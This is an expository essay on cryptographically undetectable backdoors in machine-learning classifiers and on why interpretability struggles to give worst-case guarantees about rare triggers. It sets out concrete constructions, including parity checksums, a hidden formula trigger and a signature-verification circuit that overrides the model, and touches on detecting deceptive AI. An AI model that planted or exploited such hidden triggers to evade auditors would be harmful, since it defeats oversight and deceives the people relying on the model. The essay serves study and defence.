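# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what interpretability can guarantee about rare behaviour

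## Backdoors, efficient procedures and computational hiding

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted property that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's behaviour on chosen inputs, while the model does what its owner expects on others. Security researchers had been building backdoors and tools to find them for years before Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the methods of cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They proved, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier can backdoor any classifier so that no feasible amount of testing reveals it. For certain simple networks, even reading every number inside the model does not help. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to vouch for an AI system by studying its insides. How serious a problem depends on what the theorems cover, and words such as "efficient"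 and "negligible" have technical meanings in them.

### The bank and its supplier

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts θ using a large set of examples with known answers, until the network gets most of them right. After training, the network is a fixed function, and its owner can copy every weight and run the network on any input. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* says that an organisation might have somebody else do the training because it lacks the expertise or the computing power.

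Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a supplier, which they name Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes in a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as Snoogle claimed. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last few bits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. Which change works depends on a secret that Snoogle keeps. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which it alters a few bits of a customer's application so that the bank's own model approves the loan.

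The secret is the key, and the altered application is the trigger. Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and returns it with a key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns a new input x′, within a set distance of x, on which the model gives the opposite answer.

The bank's spot checks were unlikely to catch this. If an application takes up 300 bits, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible applications, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the bank can try only a few million.

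A clean model is what the agreed training procedure produces when nobody has planted anything. It may still have faults, since small, deliberate changes to an input can fool ordinary classifiers. Researchers have studied these altered inputs, called "adversarial examples", since 2013. Anyone who looks hard enough can exploit them, whereas a backdoor is meant for the people who hold its key. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a dishonest trainer can imitate a training procedure that guarantees a model has no adversarial examples, but deliver a model in which every input has one.

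### Looking inside

The bank might ask for more than test scores and hire someone to study the model's internals. The branch of AI research that does this is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers examine a network's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and alter them to see what causes what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such interventions in its definition of the field. A typical result is a circuit, meaning a small part of the network with a description of what it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one from a small model trained on Python code. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One neuron detects an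 opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a third component carries that information to the place where the text must close. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and left the rest. They are confident that the mechanism is right "on our task distribution". Findings in the field are usually of this kind, giving a causal account, checked by experiment, for inputs from a stated source. The field also has a larger aim, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes. It counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other practical goal.

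### Efficient procedures and negligible chances

An auditor with unlimited time could run the bank's model on all 2³⁰⁰ possible applications. Real auditors have limited time, and cryptographers have a standard way to distinguish what can be computed within such limits from what can't.

Each scheme has a size n, called the security parameter. For encryption, n is usually the length of the key in bits. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in n, such as n² or 50n³. Trying every n-bit key takes 2ⁿ steps, so it is not efficient. At 2018 cloud-computing prices, 2⁵⁰ processor cycles cost about $3.50 and 2⁷⁵ cost about $130 million, according to Rosulek's textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*. For 2¹²⁸ cycles, Rosulek gives no dollar figure and instead describes the computation as "a billion human civilizations' worth of effort".

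Polynomial time is a rough standard for efficiency, since it includes procedures that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which nobody could run in practice. Cryptographers keep the definition because repeating an efficient procedure a polynomial number of times is still efficient, so they don't need to treat a patient attacker separately.

An interpretability researcher might object that human judgement is not an algorithm. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a set of university course notes, considers the same objection about human codebreakers. It leaves the philosophical question open but argues that modern systems are so complex that attackers have to automate anyway. That seems fair for large networks too, since no one can read through billions of weights and software has to do most of the analysis.

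A definition of security has to consider an attacker's chance of success as well as its speed, because an attacker can always guess. A single guess at an n-bit key takes almost no computation and succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. Cryptographers want to ignore successes this unlikely, so they call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as n grows. 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and even an attacker who makes n⁴² guesses succeeds with probability only n⁴²/2ⁿ, which is still negligible. But 1/n⁵ is not, because it shrinks more slowly than 1/n⁶. For a sense of scale, Rosulek compares a probability of 2⁻²⁸ to winning the Powerball jackpot, and 2⁻⁴⁰ to getting a royal flush in two consecutive games of poker.

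### Distinguishers and their advantage

A distinguisher is any procedure that receives a model and guesses whether it is clean or backdoored. It could be a statistical test on the weights, a scan for odd neurons, or a complete circuit analysis that ends in a verdict. Its distinguishing advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

| Pr[verdict "backdoored", given a backdoored model] − Pr[verdict "backdoored", given a clean model] |

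Suppose an auditor runs a distinguisher on 1,000 backdoored models and 1,000 clean ones, and it flags 530 of the backdoored models and 500 of the clean ones. Its estimated advantage is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. A perfect distinguisher has an advantage of 1. One that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0, the same as a coin toss.

An advantage of three percentage points is useful to an auditor who can test many models. If a supplier backdoors either all of its models or none, an auditor who runs the same distinguisher on 10,000 of them should expect about 5,300 alarms in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Chance typically moves the count by about 50, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The number of models the auditor needs grows as one over the square of the advantage, so an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require roughly 2²⁰⁰ models. This is why cryptographers require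 the advantage to be negligible rather than just small.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A backdoor is undetectable if honest training and training that inserts the backdoor are computationally indistinguishable sources of models. Variants of this definition differ in how much of the model the distinguisher may see.

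"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as n grows, but the bank owns one network of a fixed size. *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) offers a refined definition that uses a specific running time and a specific advantage. The bank would need numbers of that kind to know how long its auditors would have to search.

### Ciphertext that looks random

Two sources can be computationally indistinguishable and still be very different. For example, a banking app sends encrypted messages through machines that belong to strangers, to whom the messages look like noise.

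Rosulek (2021), in *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, gives a simple scheme with this property. Alice and Bob share a short random key k and use a publicly known function F, which takes the key and a number r and returns a string of bits. To send a message, Alice picks a fresh random r, computes F(k, r), and flips each bit of her message wherever F(k, r) has a 1. She sends r along with the result. Bob computes F(k, r) and flips the same bits back. An eavesdropper without k sees two strings that look random.

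The ciphertexts are still distributed very differently from coin tosses, though. With a 128-bit key and a 1,000-bit message, a given message and a given r have at most 2¹²⁸ possible ciphertexts, one for each key, among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. Real coin tosses would produce one of them with a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁷². An eavesdropper who knew the message and had unlimited time could therefore try every key and tell the two apart almost for certain, but finding the difference takes more work than anyone can do.

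Tests cannot establish this sort of hiding, because indistinguishability is a claim about every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of yet. In 1999 the US standards agency NIST checked whether statistical tests could tell the output of candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard from true randomness, and a year later it reported that all five finalists appeared to be random. But weak generators can pass such tests too. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same problem with earlier work on backdoors, which used the word "undetectable" loosely. Without definitions and proofs, they argue, the field risked a cat-and-mouse game between new attacks and new detectors.

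### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers can prove things about tests that don't exist yet by using a reduction. The reference-work entry *Security Reduction* describes this as a proof that breaking a scheme takes at least as much work as solving a different problem that experts think is hard. They assume that somebody has a successful attack, then show how to turn it into a solution of the hard problem.

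For Alice's scheme, the hard problem is to tell F with a secret key from a table of truly random strings. Suppose an eavesdropper has a program that can tell Alice's ciphertexts from coin tosses. Someone else has a sealed box that returns a string for every r, and wants to find out whether it contains F with a secret key or the random table. They can encrypt some messages with strings from the box and run the eavesdropper's program on the results. If the box contains F, the program receives real ciphertexts. If it contains the table, each message gets its own fresh random string, so the results are as random as coin tosses unless the same r turns up twice. With 128-bit values of r and 2⁴⁰ messages, the chance of that is about 2⁻⁴⁹. The program's output therefore distinguishes F from the table with almost exactly the advantage it had against the ciphertexts. If telling F from the table is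 as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can tell the ciphertexts from coin tosses.

The proofs about reading a network's weights use the same argument. A dishonest supplier draws some of the weights from a source with a hidden pattern, where an honest one would use plain randomness. Any method that could detect the resulting models would also detect the pattern. To do that, it would have to solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, or about finding a planted cluster in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues can therefore rule out whole families of detection methods without trying them.

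The conclusion is conditional. A reduction ties the backdoor's secrecy to the hard problem and leaves open whether the problem is really hard. (A later construction, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), hides its backdoors from every distinguisher, efficient or not.)

### Inputs nobody has tried

Interpretability researchers can sometimes predict how a model will behave on inputs they have never run. Gao and colleagues found a second circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that account was right, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability whose circuits they had not analysed.

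Zhang (2026) reports a less encouraging result in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Circuits for one sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

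Nobody had hidden anything in GPT-2, but Snoogle has hidden a backdoor in its model, using a method proven to evade every efficient detector. If such backdoors can exist, what can a researcher who has explained a model guarantee about its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried?

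## Why an accurate account of typical behaviour can miss a trigger

A researcher who claims to have explained a model may be offering either a typical-case explanation or a worst-case guarantee. A typical-case explanation is an account of how the model works, judged by how well it predicts the model's behaviour on inputs drawn from a given distribution. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that holds for every input in a stated set, however rare. For example, "This account predicts the bank classifier's decisions on 99.9% of applications like last year's" is a typical-case claim, while "No change to the last eight bits of the loan amount ever turns a refusal into an approval" is a worst-case claim. A single counterexample refutes the worst-case claim but barely affects the typical-case one.

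An explanation can be excellent by the first standard and worthless by the second. This takes no cryptography, only a trigger that is rare.

### What an average cannot register

Call the clean model f and the backdoored one f\*. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a backdoor is hidden using random inputs from a distribution D. The two models must disagree on such an input with probability at most ε, but they must disagree on the trigger.

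Now take any score between 0 and 1 that depends on an input and on the model's output there. It might be 1 when the output matches an explanation's prediction and 0 when it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average over D. To compare the two models, subtract one average from the other. Wherever f and f\* give the same output, their scores cancel. Wherever they differ, the scores are at most 1 apart, and inputs of that sort turn up with probability at most ε. So

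| average score of f − average score of f\* | ≤ (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε

If ε is one in a billion, an explanation that predicts the clean model on 99.9% of inputs also predicts the backdoored model on at least 99.8999999%. No benchmark could detect that difference, and a better scoring rule wouldn't help, because the bound holds for every scoring rule.

Random testing does no better. One test misses the disagreement with probability 1 − ε, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Nε). With ε = 10⁻⁹, a million tests all miss it with probability e^(−0.001), or about 0.999. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement, an auditor would need about three billion tests.

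A million tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the model fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs from D. That may be enough if the bank worries only about accidents, though a service that answers a billion queries a day would still run into a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. The figure doesn't help against Snoogle, because Snoogle's customers are not a random draw from D. They arrive with triggers already in their applications.

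Auditors could instead test on a distribution in which triggers are common, where the bound would allow a large difference in scores. But they would have to know roughly what triggers look like, and often they have no examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem with strategic deception, where a model deliberately misleads people in pursuit of a goal. It is hard to see how researchers could test a detector for strategic deception without cases they are reasonably sure are genuine.

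The other response is to examine the models' internals. The bound covers scores that depend on outputs, but two models can agree on almost every input and still compute their answers quite differently. A method that uses the internals might therefore tell them apart easily.

### A trigger made of ordinary steps

It seems natural that a rare output should need a rare event somewhere inside the model. If so, an auditor could record how often each component is in each state, and treat anything unusual as suspicious. Thomas Read found a small formula that defeats this check, and Christiano and colleagues use it to show how sophisticated such a defence would have to be. Here it is for four input bits, with x4x2 as shorthand for "x4 AND x2":

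f = x4x3

f\* = ((x1 OR x4x2) x2 OR x4x3) x3

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), f gives 0 and f\* gives 1. They agree on the other fifteen inputs. The formula for f\* has six gates, and the table shows the value at each gate for the trigger input.

| Gate in f\* | What it receives on the trigger | Inputs (of 16) that give the same pattern | Inputs (of 16) that give this gate's rarest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
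| A = x4 AND x2 | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B = x1 OR A | 1, 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C = B AND x2 | 1, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| D = x4 AND x3 | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| E = C OR D | 1, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Output = E AND x3 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |

Nothing in the second column is unusual, because the pattern each gate receives on the trigger is one it also receives on at least a quarter of all inputs.

With four bits, the trigger is one input in sixteen, which is not much rarer than the patterns each gate receives. But the formula extends to any number of bits n by adding more stages of the same kind. The only trigger is then n − 1 ones followed by a zero, and every gate still receives every possible pattern with probability at least 1/8. With n = 30, there are 84 gates and one trigger among about 1.07 billion inputs.

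The concealment comes from the OR gates. Each stage of the formula passes a single bit to the next. When the last input bit is 1, a stage copies the current input bit, so it passes on a 1 half the time. When the last input bit is 0, a stage passes on a 1 only if every input bit so far has been 1, which becomes rarer with each stage. The next gate receives the same value in both cases, so the rare 1s are hidden among the common ones.

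A few lines of algebra bring the trigger into view. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives

(x1 OR x4x2) x2 = x1x2 OR x4x2

and putting that into the whole formula gives

f\* = x1x2x3 OR x4x2x3 OR x4x3

The middle term is redundant, because x4x3 is true whenever x4x2x3 is. Removing it leaves x1x2x3 OR x4x3, where x1x2x3 is the backdoor and x4x3 is f. With 30 bits, the backdoor term is a product of 29 of them, which is true for one random input in 537 million. The check on activation statistics works in this form because the rare event now has its own component.

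Much interpretability work describes a component by the inputs that activate it. Someone could correctly describe every gate of the original f\* this way and never mention the trigger, because the trigger depends on how the gates combine. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before checking it. I don't expect this to be fast in general, because multiplying out 30 brackets of two terms each can produce more than a billion terms, which is as slow as trying every input.

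The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where this work began, has tried to estimate the probability of rare events from a model's structure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI system that causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe on a given input is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not have produced that number. But someone has to find the 20 features first. The multiplication also fails if the features are not independent, and the gates in Read's formula are far from independent.

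Finding the features is hard because researchers train a common tool, the sparse autoencoder, to keep average error low. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. It is trained on recorded activations, and if catastrophic inputs are rare, the recordings probably contain none. The Alignment Research Center points out that even a perfectly computed average might not help, because a feature for "lethality" could be almost useless for modelling typical inputs and still be the one that matters. In the centre's experiments, its structural methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare event more often than ordinary sampling would.

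### Listing every feature

If researchers could list every feature a model represents, they might be able to rule out a behaviour without ever encountering its trigger, by checking that no feature on the list produces it. This hope dates from 2022, when researchers at Anthropic were studying superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, and they saw a complete list of features as a big step towards that. Researchers could then check every feature instead of every input, and there would be far fewer features than the 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs.

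They had in mind the subtler claim that no "deception" feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not think the absence of such a feature was the right thing to look for, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception to understand a novel. They also expected every route to a complete list to look very difficult for large language models.

Read's formula shows why the circuits matter as much as the list of parts. A complete inventory of f\* is six lines long, and the trigger is not on it. To rule out the trigger, a researcher has to account for every way the listed parts can combine.

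A real network has a great many combinations, most of them weak. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so one feature's activity slightly changes the others'. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the connections that cause this "interference weights". They now see these weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

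Weak effects can add up to a large one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 interactions each push an output up or down by 0.01, and the model changes its answer if the total reaches 5. On a typical input the pushes mostly cancel and the total is around 0.3. If their directions are as independent as coin tosses, the chance of reaching 5 is below 10⁻⁵⁴. An account that left out all 1,000 interactions would be right on every input anyone ever sampled, but an input that lined up all the pushes would bring the total to 10. Real interactions are not coin tosses, and there may be no input that lines them all up, but a researcher who has discarded them as noise can't know whether one exists. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) offers some support for this concern. In its toy networks, vulnerability to small adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition set in, though the researchers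 hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

The same applies to the part of a model's output that an explanation leaves out. If this remainder has an average size of 0.001, it could still be zero on almost every input and a million on one input in a billion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), reports that methods such as sparse autoencoders leave a significant error "which shows no signs of going away". The team writes that perfect reconstruction would be fantastic, but questions what a lower, non-zero error means. It may mean little for a worst-case guarantee, which depends on which inputs have the errors. The team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific safety problems.

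Neel Nanda, who did much to popularise interpretability, used to believe it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, but rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). One reason is that current tools miss things and nobody has a ground truth to check them against. Another is that models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. The reason most relevant to triggers is the difficulty of proving a negative: "How much of the model do you need to understand? 90%? 99%? 99.99%?" Nanda argues that finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence, but failing to find one shows little.

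This argument is a forecast about research and does not rest on cryptography. Nanda acknowledges that important capabilities, including deception, may well be in the clean part of the model, and that large numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that humans would not. Nanda also thinks that testing outputs alone has equally serious problems, and wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence.

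A commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run their explanation in place of the model, which would remove any deception hidden in the other 0.1%. This is a good idea, since researchers would not have to find the deception to remove it. The replies raised two difficulties. First, explanations so far account for something like 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. Second, a reconstruction can "smuggle in" behaviour through the exact values of its activations, and a long list of heuristics, each sensible alone, might combine into something nobody foresaw. Read's formula shows the second difficulty on a smaller scale.

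Some researchers still think full understanding is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by one of the people behind the sparse circuits described earlier, points to progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. The newer method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models specially trained for the purpose. The essay concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One reader objected that a perfect answer to any question about a model requires an argument that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer", which is a worst-case guarantee.

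For very small networks, researchers can come close to giving a complete account of a model's behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny models for testing explanations. One has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The function it computes consists of a handful of flat pieces, and the researchers worked out what happens on each. They found that the model goes wrong only when the two numbers are within about one part in 2,000 of each other. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Their account covers every pair of numbers, including untested ones, so it would reveal any trigger.

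The method does not carry over to larger models, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. The largest model in the collection that the researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They could roughly describe what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, but most of the other eleven had denser connections, and the approximations got worse as the neurons got more complex. They also judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's accuracy over random inputs, which is an average. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

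## Definitions of undetectability, and a backdoor that testing cannot find

Counting how often each gate fires does not reveal the trigger in Read's formula, but a few lines of algebra do. Cryptographers want backdoors that no efficient method can reveal. To prove that they have one, they first need to define what the dishonest supplier does and what the auditor can see.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

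Goldwasser and colleagues call the supplier's two procedures Backdoor and Activate, and the honest one Train. All three must be efficient. Train draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 ("approve") or −1 ("refuse"). Backdoor draws examples from the same distribution but returns a different classifier h̃, along with a key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a triggered input x′ that meets two conditions:

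‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The bars stand for a distance between inputs, such as the number of entries that differ, and γ is a fixed limit on that distance. Without the limit, Snoogle could get an approval without any backdoor by submitting a richer customer's application instead. The second condition requires the answer to flip. In a variant of the definition, Activate also takes the answer that the key-holder wants. The variant suits Snoogle better because no customer will pay to turn an approval into a refusal.

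The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, h is computationally indistinguishable from h̃. Whether a backdoor is detectable therefore depends on what Train is. Suppose the bank's contract tells the supplier to build in a circuit that checks digital signatures, so that the supplier can later prove it made the model. Finding such a circuit in the delivered model would then be no evidence of a backdoor, whereas it would expose the supplier's tampering if the contract specified only ordinary training.

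The definition comes in three strengths, depending on what the auditor can see:

- For black-box undetectability, the auditor can run the model on any inputs it likes but sees only the outputs.
- For white-box undetectability, the auditor gets the complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. This is the strongest form, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model.
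- For statistic-access undetectability, the auditor learns only averages over D, such as the error rate. The bound on average scores in the previous section shows that any sufficiently rare trigger passes this test.

Even black-box undetectability requires Snoogle to deliver a good model, because the bank's accuracy test would distinguish h̃ from h if h̃ were noticeably less accurate. For the same reason, triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in D.

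A separate property, non-replicability, means that having triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Suppose a customer has the model and can buy triggered versions of as many applications as they like, while an outsider has only the model. Each tries to produce a new pair of similar applications that get opposite answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any efficient strategy the customer might use, the outsider has one whose success rate is at most negligibly lower.

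The definition compares two people because many models have ordinary adversarial examples that an outsider can find, so a definition that ruled out all new pairs would be impossible for them to satisfy. It also requires that Snoogle never supplied the triggered application in the pair. Otherwise, the customer could take a triggered application they had already bought, change a few bits so that it no longer works, and present the two as a "new" pair.

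### Planted triggers and ordinary adversarial examples

Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, planted triggers are meant to require a key. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the planted changes can also be much smaller. Even without a backdoor, a typical random point in d dimensions lies within roughly √d of the boundary where a classifier's answer flips. One of their backdoors needs a change of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the backdoor needs a change of about 10, compared with up to about 100 without it.

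This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because √d is only what geometry guarantees, and a clever attacker may do better. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that Goldwasser and colleagues never work out what an attacker without the key could achieve. An efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key-holder on their backdoor. The paper proposes measuring a backdoor's strength as a ratio. Its own backdoors make two different inputs produce almost the same output, so the strength is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can reach, divided by the largest gap the key-holder ever ends up with. A ratio above 1 means the key-holder can always bring the outputs closer together than such an attacker can.

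### A checksum on twelve signs

The simplest backdoor is a password. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks the least significant bits of its input for a fixed password. If the password is there, the model gives the answer encoded in the neighbouring bits. The password is in the model's code, so anyone who reads the code can find it and use it on any input.

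Goldwasser and colleagues start from a similar idea but spread the password over the whole input. Their checksum uses only the sign of each input number, recorded as 1 for zero or positive and 0 for negative. Snoogle divides the positions into n blocks and picks a secret string v of n random bits. The parity of a block is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The checksum passes if each block's parity matches the corresponding bit of v.

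In this example, the input is twelve numbers in three blocks of four, and v = 1, 0, 1. Snoogle also reserves one position, here the twelfth, for the answer it wants. A customer's application has a 0 there, meaning "refuse", and Snoogle wants to change that to "approve".

| Block | Required parity | Original signs | Original parity | Altered signs | Altered parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
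| 2 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 |

Snoogle first sets the twelfth sign to 1, which happens to correct the parity of block 3. Block 2 still has the wrong parity, so Snoogle flips one of its signs. Any of them would work, because flipping a single sign always changes the parity. After these two changes, the checksum passes. A switch at the end of the network then replaces the classifier's decision with the twelfth sign, which is now "approve". In the worst case, Snoogle would have to make four changes, one for the answer and one for each block.

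The bank would soon find the backdoor in this toy version. Each block has the right parity with probability 1/2, so a random input passes with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. Of the 4,096 possible sign patterns, 512 pass, and for all of those the model's output does not depend on its classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2048, for inputs with many more than 2,048 numbers. A given input then passes with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. Choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help the bank, since each failed test rules out just one of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible strings v. After a trillion tests, the chance of having found the right one is still below 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But Snoogle never needs to change more than 2,049 signs, and the magnitudes stay the same. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is less than 1.4% of the 150,528 numbers.

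A checksum can therefore defeat testing without any cryptography. Its weakness is that v is written into the network, so someone who reads the network can learn v and make triggers. Anyone who knows how the blocks are laid out can also recover v from a single triggered application by computing the parity of each block, so a customer could start selling triggers in competition with Snoogle.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

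Snoogle needs a check that the model can perform but that nobody can learn to pass by studying the model. A digital signature scheme provides one, using a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. The holder of sk can produce a signature σ for any message, and anyone with vk can check it. Without sk, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of the attacker's choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption cryptographers work with.

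Snoogle divides each input into three parts. The bit y carries the answer it wants, the last n bits are where a signature σ would go, and w is everything else. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To get an approval, Snoogle sets y = 0, signs the message (w, 0) with sk, and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. In an honest application, the ordinary data in those positions will not be a valid signature, so the original classifier h determines the output.

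Suppose an efficient program could read all of h̃ and find an input on which h̃ and h differ. A forger who has only a verification key vk could use that program to forge signatures. The forger would train a classifier h, add the check for vk, and run the program on the resulting h̃. None of this requires the signing key sk, because h̃ contains vk but not sk. By the formula, h̃ and h can differ only on inputs where verification accepts, so any input the program finds must contain a valid signature. The forger would succeed as often as the program does, so if the signature scheme is secure, the program's success rate must be negligible.

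The backdoor is black-box undetectable because an auditor who only runs the model sees nothing unusual unless a test input contains a valid signature. Testing therefore fails even if the auditor uses the weights to choose the inputs.

The backdoor is also non-replicable. A customer with a thousand triggered applications has a thousand signatures, but these don't help the customer sign new messages. The proof also covers ordinary adversarial examples. An outsider who has only the model can generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into the model, and run the customer's strategy on it, supplying any triggered inputs the strategy calls for. If the strategy ends with a new pair of inputs that get opposite answers, neither answer came from a signature, because that would be a forgery. The pair must exploit a flaw in h itself, so it works on Snoogle's original model too, and the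 customer's purchases gave no advantage in finding it.

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built this backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, where nobody would see them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the clean model was 92.26% accurate. The backdoored model was 92.29% accurate when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% accurate when it was valid. On the larger images of ImageNet, the clean model and the backdoored model without a valid signature were both 80.11% accurate, and a valid signature reduced the backdoored model's accuracy to 1.03%. A single wrong pixel stopped the trigger from working.

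The experiments also show practical limits. A signature in the common Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits, which is too long for the bank's 300-bit loan applications but would easily fit in a scanned document. Signatures in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, take about 19,000 bits and were too long even for the CIFAR-10 images. Extracting them from ImageNet pictures took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification. A bank that timed its model might notice such a delay, but the definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs.

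### What an inspector could find

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verification circuit from someone who reads the network. They show that a network can carry out the check as many small tests, each on a few bits, followed by one large AND. The circuit runs alongside the classifier and can override it. It has output "reject" on every input the bank has tried.

Whether an interpretability researcher would notice the backdoor depends on the question they ask. Gao and colleagues kept only the parts of a model that matter on a given task. By that standard, an accurate account of how the model handles loan applications could leave out the verification circuit. A researcher who asked what every part of the network could do could find a large circuit that never affects the output in ordinary use but can override it.

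Snoogle could try to disguise the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signatures based on lattice problems whose verification fits into a network of depth four, which looks more like the result of ordinary training. They suspect this makes the backdoor harder to spot but could not prove it, and no one has proved that inspectors would always find it.

An inspector who finds the circuit can state exactly what makes an input a trigger, check whether any given application is one, and force the switch to "accept" to see what happens. But they cannot produce a trigger, because that would require forging a signature. They might also wonder whether the circuit is malicious, since Ngo and colleagues use the same design to prove ownership of a model and to restrict it to authorised users.

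Undetectable and unelicitable are separate properties. The signature backdoor is unelicitable even for someone who has every weight, but its presence may be easy to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for simple networks that no efficient auditor can detect from the weights, but its key is the difference between an input and its triggered version, so one such pair reveals the key.

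### Unelicitable backdoors in transformers

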